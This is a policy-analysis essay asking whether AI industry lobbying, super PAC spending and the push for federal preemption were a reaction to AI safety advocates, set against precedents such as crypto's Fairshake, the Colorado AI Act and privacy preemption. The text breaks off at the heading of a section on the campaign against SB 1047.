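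Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of the largest technology companies, see the same events as ordinary corporate strategy. When House Republicans added the moratorium to the budget bill in May 2025, the Tech Oversight Project's director, Sacha Haworth, called it "one of the Big Tech lobby's most brazen power grabs yet" (*Plot to Thwart State A.I. Laws Draws Condemnation From All Corners*, 2025). That month J.B. Branch of Public Citizen told a House subcommittee that the industry's claims about innovation and China followed "a familiar playbook of fear and false choices". His statement, *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, lists nine kinds of state law that preemption would threaten. They range from bans on deepfake pornography to North Dakota's requirement that doctors make healthcare decisions,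 and none is a catastrophic-risk law.

By December, Branch (2025), in *From Principles to Policy*, saw the failed moratorium, an attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and the draft executive order as a single Republican strategy backed by industry money. He put that money at $764.5 million, the political spending of large technology and electronics companies in 2024 and 2025. That total is a poor measure of what the industry spent to stop AI laws. Elon Musk alone gave 46 percent of it, and the remaining $413 million or so includes whatever technology companies spent on the presidential election for other reasons.

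### Why a few firms organise more easily than many people

Most of these critics rely on a theory from the economist Mancur Olson, whether they cite him or not. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it because each benefits from a success whether or not they contributed. In a dictionary article, *collective action* (2008), Olson explains how the result depends on numbers. In an industry of two equal firms, each gets half the benefit of any lobbying it does, which may be reason enough to lobby alone. With ten equal firms, each gets a tenth. In a group of a million, each member gets a millionth and no single contribution changes the outcome, so the group usually stays unorganised unless it can reward contributors or punish those who don't contribute. Olson writes that this is why no major country has an organisation to which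 most of its consumers belong.

He adds that when members of a group have unequal stakes, the member with the most to gain will often pay while the others benefit for free. Leading the Future looks much like this. According to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026), it had raised $75.1 million by the end of March 2026. Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million of that, and Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. Hundreds of other AI companies and investors stood to gain from its work but had given it almost nothing.

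The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning from groups to laws. He distinguished four kinds of politics by who bears the burden of a rule and who benefits from it. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) summarises them in a review of Wilson's book *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Two of them matter here. A rule that burdens a few firms and spreads its benefits widely produces "entrepreneurial" politics, so called because somebody has to take up a cause for which few of the beneficiaries will fight. A measure that benefits a few and spreads its burden widely produces "client" politics, in which the few usually get their way because hardly anybody has a reason to stop them.

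A catastrophic-risk bill is a clear case of entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers would pay for the audits and shutdown mechanisms while everyone would gain a little from a lower chance of disaster. Preemption looks like client politics, since a few companies would save money and residents of every state would lose some protection. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, although under this theory it should have passed quietly. One reason for the defeat is that the opponents included state governments, another small group with a lot to lose. Sanders and Schneier note that seventeen Republican governors signed a letter against the moratorium.

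Olson's theory also only partly explains the safety side's fundraising. In July 2026, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that groups focused on AI safety were far behind the industry in fundraising. One of them, Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had nearly $400,000 in hand. Olson would expect this of a cause that benefits everybody. But Public First's total for the elections exceeded the known spending of Leading the Future, though Meta put another $65 million into state-level super PACs. The safety side had gained a few rich backers of its own, including Anthropic, and Olson's logic applies to a few rich backers of any cause.

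Wilson would probably have disliked seeing his theory used to prove that money explains everything. He thought the view that regulation serves the regulated industry was much too simple, and compared a single-cause theory of regulatory politics to "a single explanation of politics generally, or of disease". He gave great weight to ideas, including what officials had learned in college. DeLong also cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows in advance how a rule's costs and benefits will fall, which is true of a law against disasters that have not happened.

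### What $100 million buys

The super PAC Leading the Future planned to spend $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). That is a lot of money for a legislator to face, but it is small compared with the industry's other spending. In 2026 Tom's Hardware put the planned capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for that year at about $725 billion, much of it for AI, which is about 7,250 times the super PAC's budget.

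Whether the budget is worth spending depends on what state laws would cost. Suppose that strict state rules would add 1 percent to the cost of that investment, or $7.25 billion a year. Then $100 million pays for itself within a year if it lowers the chance of such rules by 1.4 percentage points. An investor who would bear a tenth of the cost, $725 million, could justify giving $50 million alone if the gift lowered the chance by about 7 points. This illustrates Olson's argument that a donor with a large enough stake does not have to wait for the rest of the industry to agree.

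The result changes if the rules are cheap. If they had added only 0.01 percent, or $72.5 million a year, a $100 million budget would have lost money in the first year even if it was certain to stop them. SB 1047 may have been closer to this case, since it capped penalties and covered only a handful of developers. Stopping that one bill therefore does not easily explain a national super PAC. The donors must have feared something bigger, such as stricter laws in many states, or had reasons that a cost estimate does not capture.

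The comparison has other limits. The four companies that would spend the $725 billion are not the donors who paid for Leading the Future, and most of their spending would probably go ahead under any state law proposed so far. The comparison also shows only that the industry could easily afford to enter elections, which it could also have afforded to do in 2022.

### Before 2024, across all rules, and by borrowed methods

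If the industry would have organised anyway, there should be signs of it before SB 1047, and there are some. Lovely cites a count by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, of roughly $94 million spent on AI lobbying in the first quarter of 2023. The figure probably includes the same companies' lobbying on other issues, so it shows that they had a large political operation but not that they aimed it at AI rules. He also quotes a Politico report of May 2024 on an alliance of technology giants, start-ups and venture capitalists that was spending millions to persuade Washington that fears of an AI apocalypse were overblown. The alliance was evidently at work before SB 1047 became a national controversy. But it was campaigning against the safety movement's main idea, which is evidence against the view that the movement made no difference.

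Wiener had already heard a version of the preemption argument from telecoms and cable companies, in a dispute that did not involve a catastrophic-risk bill. When he was promoting California's net neutrality law, which limits how internet providers may favour some traffic over other traffic, they kept telling him to leave the matter to Washington. He told Lovely that the same companies were making it impossible for Congress to act.

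The view also implies that companies should resist costly rules equally hard whether or not safety advocates wrote them. The best single test is California in 2024, when the legislature considered dozens of AI bills at once, and the result goes against the view. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), none of the bills attracted more disdain from large companies, founders and investors than SB 1047. Lovely himself reports that many of SB 1047's opponents spoke favourably of other bills aimed at AI's immediate harms.

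The prediction can be defended in two ways. First, lobbyists can praise a rival bill without giving anything up, and they might have stopped if it had come close to passing. Second, resistance should rise with cost, and SB 1047 was the bill that exposed the largest developers to enforcement by the state Attorney General. The second defence is fair, but the bill covered so few companies that it is unclear how much of the outcry was about cost.

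The moratorium supports the prediction better. Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech's AI Moratorium Disaster for Consumer Protection* described it as an attempt to block laws on chatbots, revenge pornography and scams. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks that the largest firms want a more permissive legal environment as well as clarity, and that preemption remained one of the industry's top priorities after the Senate vote. Both organisations oppose preemption and infer its purpose, but the moratorium's breadth is evident from its text.

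The third prediction, that the industry would copy methods from earlier fights, has the strongest support. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the founders of Leading the Future modelled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network of 2024, whose spokesman, Josh Vlasto, became one of the new group's leaders. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traces much of the wider campaign to former staff of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm with close ties to the crypto effort. When Leading the Future launched, Lisa Gilbert, co-president of Public Citizen, said other technology companies had learned from crypto that "big spending in politics pays off" (Public Citizen's *Money in Politics Reforms Have Never Been More Necessary*).

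Online betting companies, which AI safety advocates never threatened, also have their own super PAC. Public Citizen found that by the end of March 2026 they had given $46 million to influence federal elections, including $43 million to that super PAC, Win for America. AI and Big Tech companies had given $60 million. Corporations of all kinds had by then spent $517 million on the 2026 midterms, nearly three times as much as in the whole previous midterm cycle, so an AI super PAC looks less like an extraordinary reaction in 2026 than it would have in 2022. The betting companies may have had their own provocations, since state legislatures tax and regulate them heavily, but their example shows that an industry can form a super PAC of this type and size without being provoked by a movement like effective altruism.

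### Timing and targets

Critics of this view can accept that AI companies dislike regulation and still ask why they entered elections in August 2025 and why they targeted Alex Bores. The money at stake was already large in 2023, so financial interest alone does not explain the timing. Olson gives a partial answer, that even groups that can organise usually take "quite some time" to do it, but this would fit almost any date.

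Crypto's example explains the timing better than SB 1047 does, since the AI industry had already beaten that bill. Fairshake's success in November 2024 showed what a single-industry super PAC could do, and the AI version followed nine months later with some of the same people. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) also describes the AI donors as drawing on that success. Catastrophic-risk bills may still have played a smaller part, because the new state bills of 2025 gave the investors something to keep campaigning about.

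The choice of targets is harder to explain by financial interest. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups that neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act would have covered, so rules on the largest developers should have been a low priority for the firm. Lovely replies that it also holds a stake in OpenAI and that Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board. Those ties give the firm a direct interest, but no reason to target a legislator who wrote a catastrophic-risk law over legislators who wrote costlier laws on other subjects.

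### Companies on the other side

Anthropic faces the same rules as OpenAI and Google and competes for the same customers, yet it pledged $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reported that Anthropic employees "of all ranks" had joined safety activists and donors loosely tied to effective altruism in discussing how to counter Leading the Future. If commercial interest determined a company's position, the three firms should have been on the same side.

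Anthropic's earlier record gives Lovely some evidence. In 2024 it belonged to TechNet while TechNet opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic's own letter on the bill disappointed safety groups, which had expected the company to welcome oversight. According to the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen, whose analysis Lovely quotes, Anthropic also asked for weaker whistleblower protections, optional audits and no duty on cloud providers to identify their customers. It got none of the three. Its co-founder Jack Clark had told Vox in 2023 that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours". On this reading, Anthropic behaved in 2024 like a company with commercial interests to protect, although it was more cooperative than its rivals.

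Anthropic's later conduct needs another explanation, and self-interest is a possible one. A company that already tests its models and publishes safety plans would pay less to comply than a rival that doesn't, and rules would protect it from being undercut. David Sacks made a similar argument when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. But if self-interest explains Anthropic's resistance to one bill, its support for other rules and its rivals' opposition to them, then no company's choice could be evidence against the view. A more modest version avoids this problem by holding that companies normally oppose regulation out of self-interest, but that the beliefs of their founders and staff can override that interest. That version allows that Andreessen's beliefs mattered too, and he had publicly stated his opinion of the safety movement in 2023.

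## How the industry fought rules that safety advocates did not write

The technology industry has faced many rules that safety advocates had no part in, and its response to them is the best available guide to how it usually reacts to regulation. The oldest cases date from the 1990s and mostly involve companies that had no stake in SB 1047. The most recent involve some of the same trade groups and donors as the AI campaigns, which makes them easier to compare with those campaigns but harder to treat as separate evidence.

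### Asking Congress to stop the states

In October 1998, President Bill Clinton signed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred states and local governments from putting new taxes on internet access for three years. It also barred them from taxing online sales in ways that did not apply to the same sales offline. Online businesses argued that a young industry could otherwise face separate demands from thousands of tax authorities. Governors and mayors objected to losing revenue and control over their own taxes. Congress temporarily let states that already taxed internet access continue, renewed the ban several times, and made it permanent in 2016.

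Like the moratorium proposed in 2025, the act did not replace state rules with federal ones, but it covered only taxes. The industry asked for it when there was no movement like the safety advocates' to react to, which shows that the industry already wanted federal preemption more than 25 years ago. The case offers no evidence about super PACs, which did not exist until 2010.

Privacy is a closer precedent. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, and large companies responded by asking for a federal law that would replace state ones. In September 2019 the chief executives of 51 companies, including Amazon and IBM, signed a letter asking Congress for one. The letter came from the Business Roundtable, an association of large employers. Congress came closest in 2022, when a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill that would have overridden most state privacy laws. Californians objected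 to losing their stricter law, and the full House never voted on the bill. *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, counts 19 state privacy laws by June 2025.

AEI blames the deadlock largely on Senator Maria Cantwell, who it says opposes any federal law that would supersede California's. That explanation is too simple, because in April 2024 Cantwell and a House Republican proposed a privacy bill that would have displaced most state privacy laws, and it also failed. According to the article, Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, drew on what he had seen happen with privacy. The article also quotes an unnamed technology executive who said his company could defend its conduct in court but might never be "technically compliant" with every state's rules.

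The patchwork argument that companies later used against state AI laws was already familiar from debates over privacy law, and at least one person applied it to AI for that reason. The privacy precedent explains the form of Thierer's proposal better than its timing, since he made it in 2024, the year of SB 1047.

Companies also resisted rules on algorithms before SB 1047. Oduro (2025), in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, lists a 2021 California bill on automated decisions and the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 among the measures that business groups tried to stall or weaken by warning of harm to innovation. Oduro works for Data & Society, a research institute that favours such laws, and she asserts this pattern more than she documents it. Neither bill became law, but most bills fail, so this does not show that lobbying stopped them.

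Federal lobbying figures suggest that the industry began to mobilise before Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. OpenSecrets counted about 160 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022, 450 in 2023 and 650 in 2024. The number almost tripled in the year before the bill, then grew by less than half in the year of the bill.

The count includes every organisation that mentions AI in its lobbying reports, including universities, hospitals and the safety groups themselves, many of which wanted something other than less regulation. 2023 was also the first full year after ChatGPT's launch and the year prominent researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. Both the launch and the warnings probably brought lobbyists to Washington, but the totals do not show how many came for each reason.

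### Fairshake

Fairshake, the model for Leading the Future, is a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry launched in 2023. Its main backers were Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange; the payments company Ripple; and Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested heavily in crypto start-ups. It works with two affiliates, one for Republican candidates and one for Democrats.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had sued both Ripple and Coinbase, and several senators wanted stricter rules for the industry. Fairshake was therefore also a counter-mobilization, but against regulators and legislators.

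The Los Angeles Times reports that Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races in 2024. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a progressive Democrat, in California's Senate primary, and $40 million helping the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who led the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of crypto. They also backed the primary challengers who beat two House Democrats, Cori Bush and Jamaal Bowman, whom an industry group had rated among the harshest critics of digital assets.

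Few people choose a senator for his views on digital assets, so Fairshake's advertisements mostly avoided crypto and attacked or praised candidates on subjects that voters already cared about. Politicians knew who was paying and why, and they learned that opposing the industry can end a career even if no voter minds that opposition. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, told the newspaper that members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model".

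It is hard to say how many elections the money decided. Fairshake backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, but it could choose races with likely winners. Brown might have lost his seat without the spending, since Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points the same day. The money may frighten legislators anyway, because they only have to believe that it could beat them.

Fairshake's spending rose by a quarter in 2026, to $166 million according to NDTV Profit, which calls it the top corporate-backed federal super PAC. That is about three times the known spending of Leading the Future. By then the threat that had prompted Fairshake had mostly gone. The Securities and Exchange Commission had dropped its case against Coinbase early in 2025, and Congress had passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of crypto token tied to the dollar. The industry may still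 have hoped for further legislation, but Fairshake's spending should have fallen if it followed provocation.

This makes an industry's spending weaker evidence of what provoked it. A super PAC that has won once has staff, donors and a reputation to maintain, so it has reasons to continue whether or not anybody is attacking the industry. The size of the AI network in 2026 therefore does not show that safety advocates provoked it greatly.

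### The Colorado AI Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 205 is the best comparison with SB 1047. Legislators considered the two bills in the same spring, but Colorado's concerned algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophe. Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. The act applied to "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, insurance, medical care or a place at school.

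The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes separate duties for a "developer", such as a company that makes software to rank job applicants, and a "deployer", such as an employer that buys it. Both would have had to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable discrimination. The developer would also have had to give the employer enough documentation to assess the system's impact, and to tell the Attorney General within 90 days of learning that the system had discriminated or was likely to.

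The employer had to run a risk management programme, complete the impact assessment and review the system every year. It also had to tell applicants that the software played a part in the decision, let them correct errors in their data, and let rejected applicants appeal to a human where this was technically feasible. A company that did what the act listed would be presumed to have taken reasonable care.

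Only Colorado's Attorney General could enforce the act. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. That is far smaller than the penalties in SB 1047, although a system that judges thousands of people could produce thousands of violations. The larger difference was that Colorado's act covered employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals as well as software companies.

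### Who wanted Colorado's law and who did not

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, sponsored the bill. He had worked with James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, on identical bills for their two states, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. As Colorado's bill neared its final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said he would veto the Connecticut version. Rodriguez went ahead alone, although the administration of Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, wanted him to set up a task force instead.

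The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) lists the witnesses at a House committee hearing on the evening of 4 May 2024. TechNet, the trade group that would oppose SB 1047 that summer, asked for amendments, as did the Colorado Technology Association, the state chamber of commerce, bankers, insurers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Colorado branch of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed the bill outright, as did the Denver chamber of commerce. One witness supported it, and no AI safety group testified. The hearing gives no sign that safety advocates organised the bill, though a single hearing cannot prove that they took no interest in it.

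David Stauss, a lawyer who follows the act, recalled in Andrews' *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* that the main criticism at the time was that the bill was too friendly to business. He said start-ups and venture capital turned against it "almost immediately" after it passed. Technology companies and the Consumer Technology Association, another trade group, had already urged Polis to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

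Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed the act on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". In his signing letter he warned that a patchwork of state laws could hamper innovation and competition. He asked for federal action, and for changes to the act before it took effect in February 2026. Soon afterwards he, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised in a joint letter to revise it.

By Stauss's dates, the California Senate passed SB 1047 four days after Polis signed the Colorado act, and Andreessen Horowitz published its "Little Tech" agenda in July. The investors who turned against Colorado's law may have done so partly because SB 1047 had made them look more closely at state legislatures. If so, the opposition in Colorado was not entirely independent of safety advocacy. The opposition before the signing is better evidence for the comparison, and it was milder. TechNet negotiated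 over Colorado's discrimination bill in the spring but opposed California's catastrophic-risk bill in the summer.

### Two years of delay

A bill to amend the act failed in the spring of 2025. Stauss attributes this partly to a dispute between companies that develop AI and companies that deploy it over who should be responsible for how a customer uses a model after its release. Representative Brianna Titone, another of the act's sponsors, then used a filibuster to block an attempt to simply delay the act. Polis supported a moratorium on state AI laws that Congress was considering, which would have stopped his state from enforcing the act he had signed.

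In August he called a special session, mainly to fill an $800 million gap in the state budget, and added the AI act to the agenda. The mayors of Denver, Colorado Springs and Aurora asked legislators to stop the act from taking effect as planned, because they feared it would drive away companies and jobs, according to Colorado Politics' *Pause new law on artificial intelligence, Colorado mayors urge lawmakers* (2025).

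Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, cites an Axios Denver analysis of state records which found that more than 100 companies and organisations then hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill during a six-day session. Amazon, large health care companies and a coalition of technology chief executives each hired several.

Rodriguez offered a shorter law that focused on disclosure, and by the Sunday night of the session leading Democrats believed they had a deal. The deal collapsed over "joint and several liability", under which a person who suffers discrimination can claim the full damages from either the developer or the deployer. Rodriguez had included protections for companies in some circumstances, then removed them. By the time he withdrew the liability clause altogether, it was too late. He replaced his whole bill with one that only moved the act's effective date from 1 February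 to 30 June 2026. Titone withdrew her sponsorship. Clark Hill's *Colorado's AI Law Delayed Until June 2026* quotes her as saying of the large technology companies that "they do not want any liability".

This supports Garrison Lovely's claim that companies resist liability most of all, and it involves a law that no safety advocate wrote. The Center for Democracy and Technology, Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Towards Justice, a workers' rights group, accused technology and venture capital groups of demanding the "gutting" of the act while lobbying Congress to block it. The Colorado AFL-CIO had opposed the bill in 2024 but was now defending it.

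Simon thought the outcome showed that the law was resilient, because 150 lobbyists had won a delay only slightly longer than the one its supporters had already offered. The legislature repealed the law nine months later.

### xAI, the Justice Department and the replacement

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on 9 April 2026 to stop Colorado from enforcing the act. Its complaint, which Cahill summarises, makes four constitutional claims:

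- the act violates freedom of speech, because it would force xAI to change how it trains and instructs its chatbot Grok and to publish statements about bias;
- it regulates work done outside Colorado, where xAI has no offices;
- its main terms are too vague;
- it violates equal protection, because it forbids some unequal treatment but exempts treatment meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

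The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on 24 April, using the equal protection argument. An assistant attorney general said that Colorado wanted companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). The executive order of December 2025 had directed the department to bring this kind of suit.

Three days later a federal magistrate judge suspended enforcement. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* explains that xAI and Weiser had both asked for the order, though some headlines presented it as a defeat for the state. Weiser agreed not to enforce the act until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI agreed not to make that request until the state had finished writing the rules for the act or its replacement. The court did not rule on whether the act was constitutional.

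Musk's part in the case does not easily fit the view that safety advocates provoked the industry. In August 2024 he publicly urged California to pass SB 1047. He then sued over Colorado's law on discrimination, and, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI has also sued over a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. His support for SB 1047 also does not fit the simplest rival view, that companies resist every rule. He seems to have objected to laws that he thought would make Grok more progressive, which has nothing to do with effective altruism and only a little to do with compliance costs. The Justice Department's statement gives a similar reason.

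On 1 May Rodriguez and other Democrats introduced Senate Bill 189 to replace the act. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination and the requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a deployer must tell people when an automated system materially influences a decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days and, if they ask, reconsider the decision with meaningful human review. Developers must supply technical documentation. Before suing, the Attorney General must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed. This requirement expires in 2030.

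In Westword's *“Massive Amounts of Money” Doomed Colorado's Landmark 2024 AI Law, Says Sponsor*, Rodriguez blamed "massive amounts of money" for the loss of his act but gave no figure. He also said that the new bill responded to the Trump administration's different direction on AI. xAI's lawsuit may have helped the bill pass the legislature in under two weeks, but it probably had little effect on the bill's content. Three weeks before the suit, in March, a working group convened by Polis had published a nearly identical draft on the recommendation of the state chamber of commerce. The group included consumer advocates, but its meetings were not fully public.

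The replacement had broad support. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the Colorado Technology Association called it meaningful progress and the coalition of unions and consumer groups called it a good first step. Rodriguez said that "everybody lost and everybody won". But the business lobby counted the bill among its major wins of the session, according to Axios' *Biz lobby claims major victories in legislative session* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the bill removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

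Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In October 2026 xAI's suit was still pending, and the Attorney General had scheduled a hearing on the draft rules for 26 October (Mills 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Federal officials kept citing the old law. In a July 2026 proposal, the Federal Trade Commission argued that federal rules displace some state AI laws and cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The executive order of December 2025 had also singled out that ban. Rules against discrimination were at least as useful to the administration's case against state AI laws as rules against catastrophic risk.

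### Connecticut's Senate Bill 5

In Connecticut, the industry opposed a state AI law by ordinary means. Lamont's veto threat had helped kill Maroney's bill in 2024, but two years later the legislature passed Senate Bill 5, a broad AI law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it at a committee hearing on 4 March 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 7 May the association wrote to Lamont asking for a veto and warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed the bill. Mills reports that Connecticut's CART Act, apparently the same statute, began to apply on 1 October and requires employers who announce mass layoffs to disclose whether AI played a part.

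In its testimony and letter, the association repeated the patchwork argument that companies had used about privacy. Other companies may have worked harder in private, but they did not change the outcome. Lamont's change of position is poor evidence that the industry had weakened, because the 2026 bill was not the one he had threatened to veto.

### How far the comparison goes

These cases suggest that much of the industry's lobbying, litigation and push for preemption would have happened without the safety movement. Companies asked Congress to stop the states in 1998 and again over privacy. In Colorado, they spent two years fighting a law that the safety movement had no visible part in writing, and their effort went far beyond the usual trade group letter. If safety advocates had never proposed a catastrophic-risk bill, the industry would still have had a Colorado law to fight and a patchwork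 of state laws to complain about, and it would very likely have asked Congress for preemption.

These cases are less informative about elections. Companies fought Colorado's law with lobbyists and a lawsuit, while the best-known campaign to punish a state legislator at the polls targeted Alex Bores, who wrote a catastrophic-risk law. This may be partly because term limits kept Rodriguez from running for his seat again in 2026. Manny Rutinel, a House sponsor of the Colorado act, is a better counterpart to Bores, since both ran for Congress that year. Rutinel won with help from Public First, and NDTV Profit's account of Leading the Future's main contests does not include his. Two candidates in very different districts are a small sample, but the contrast is consistent with the finding that catastrophic-risk bills affected whom the network targeted.

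Fairshake is the only case here that bears directly on super PACs, and it is not independent of Leading the Future. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Fairshake $23.8 million in 2025, the year they helped launch the AI network. The two groups do choose candidates separately. In 2024 Fairshake spent $2.3 million backing the opponent of Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican, and in 2026 Leading the Future planned to spend $500,000 supporting her. But their money and methods come largely from the same people, so the two should count as little more than one example of how a rich industry behaves.

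The overlap matters less if the question is what these particular donors would have done without SB 1047. Fairshake is then better evidence than an unrelated industry's super PAC, because it shows how Andreessen and Horowitz responded to a different threat to their investments. They funded a national super PAC within a year or so of feeling threatened, aimed it at individual critics, and kept funding it after most of the threat had passed. Given that record, they would probably have entered elections over AI at some point.

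Fairshake's example cannot show whether anything except the safety movement would have made venture capitalists feel as threatened about AI as they had felt about crypto. Colorado's act is the obvious candidate. They objected to it, and it covered many more of the companies they invest in than SB 1047 would have. But the governor who signed it was already promising to change it, so it gave them less reason to build a permanent organisation than a law whose supporters meant to keep it.

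## "Little Tech" and the fight over SB 1047

### Where the phrase came from

Y Combinator became one of the loudest opponents of SB 1047, but two years earlier it had asked Congress for more regulation. In January 2022 it signed a letter with Yelp and more than 30 other companies supporting the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, according to the office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, one of the bill's sponsors. The act would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of smaller businesses.

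The phrase "little tech" seems to come from the same campaign against monopolies. In Y Combinator's video *Standing Up For Startups*, the firm's president, Garry Tan, recalls first hearing it at a White House meeting with Tim Wu, a law professor who advised President Biden on competition until the start of 2023. Luther Lowe, then Yelp's policy chief and a persistent critic of Google, had taken Tan there. Tan liked the phrase because so many people in Washington were angry at "Big Tech", and start-ups could present themselves as the opposite.

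Y Combinator hired Lowe to run its public policy in October 2023. According to Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy* (2023), he expected to work on access to talent (such as immigration and bans on noncompete agreements), access to markets (such as antitrust) and AI. More than half of the companies in Y Combinator's latest intake described themselves as working on AI or related technology. Wiener had already published an outline of his bill, and Wiener (2024) later wrote that Y Combinator was among the first organisations he approached about it. The firm may have had the bill in mind when it hired Lowe, although Tan had been visiting Congress with him since November 2022 and two of Lowe's three subjects had little to do with AI.

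In *Why YC went to DC*, published in June 2024, Tan (2024) wrote that he had gone to Washington to "be the voice of little tech". He had asked officials to favour open models, impose tougher antitrust remedies and ban noncompetes. He called the safety concerns about open models overblown, but the lobbyists he warned against were Big Tech's. He did not mention SB 1047, which the California Senate had passed 13 days earlier.

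In *Politics and the Future*, Horowitz (2023) announced on 14 December 2023 that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) would support candidates for the first time. He wrote that Big Tech wanted regulation that would preserve its monopolies, so start-ups needed a voice of their own. On AI, he opposed "regulating math, FLOPs", meaning rules triggered by the number of calculations used to train a model.

Wiener introduced SB 1047 eight weeks after Horowitz's post, so Horowitz was probably thinking of Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required reports to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Wiener's bill used. The post gives the provocation view some support, since safety advocates already favoured regulating the most powerful models by their computing power. But Horowitz gave as much attention to crypto and to the regulation of biology and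 medicine. By July 2024 a16z had put nearly $50 million into political action committees, most of it into the pro-crypto committee Fairshake, according to *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024).

### The agenda of July 2024

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and promised to support politicians who backed Little Tech and oppose those who did not, regardless of party or of their positions on anything else. They had six complaints:

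- regulators were using investigations, prosecutions and threats against the blockchain industry;
- regulators were beginning to do the same to AI;
- regulators were pressing banks to cut off start-ups they disliked;
- regulators were blocking big companies from buying start-ups;
- the government favoured established suppliers when it bought for defence and intelligence;
- the government had proposed a tax on unrealised capital gains, which is a tax on investments that have risen in value before their owner sells them.

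In the agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz also asked for easier immigration for skilled workers, more nuclear power, and reform of health care, education and housing. They wrote one sentence about regulating AI and did not name SB 1047, Wiener or safety advocates. All six of their complaints concern the federal government.

Horowitz and Andreessen knew about the bill when they left it out of the agenda. Their firm had been campaigning against it for weeks, and Wiener had sent the firm a long rebuttal four days before they published the agenda. They were probably writing for the presidential election. In *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), a podcast episode released eleven days after the agenda, they compared the two candidates' policies on crypto, AI and taxes and said whom they would support. The omission is weak evidence of what worried them, since a state bill may not have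 seemed to belong in a national manifesto. Still, if they had thought safety advocates were the main threat to start-ups, a list of threats to start-ups was an obvious place to say so.

Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, dismissed the agenda as a venture capitalist's wish list. He argues that a16z opposes Big Tech only when it competes with a16z's start-ups, and is happy for Big Tech to buy them. The agenda's complaint about blocked acquisitions supports him. Karpf is hostile to the firm, but he doesn't mention SB 1047 in his explanation either. He thought crypto holdings, taxes and dislike of the Federal Trade Commission were enough to account for the agenda.

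"Little Tech" therefore covered two programmes that agreed on AI but partly conflicted over the largest technology companies. Y Combinator wanted the government to restrain Google and Amazon, while a16z wanted it to stop interfering when such companies bought start-ups. Lowe told Axios that many venture capitalists "don't want to bite the hand that feeds them", since they recover their investments by selling start-ups to the largest companies.

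### The campaign against the bill

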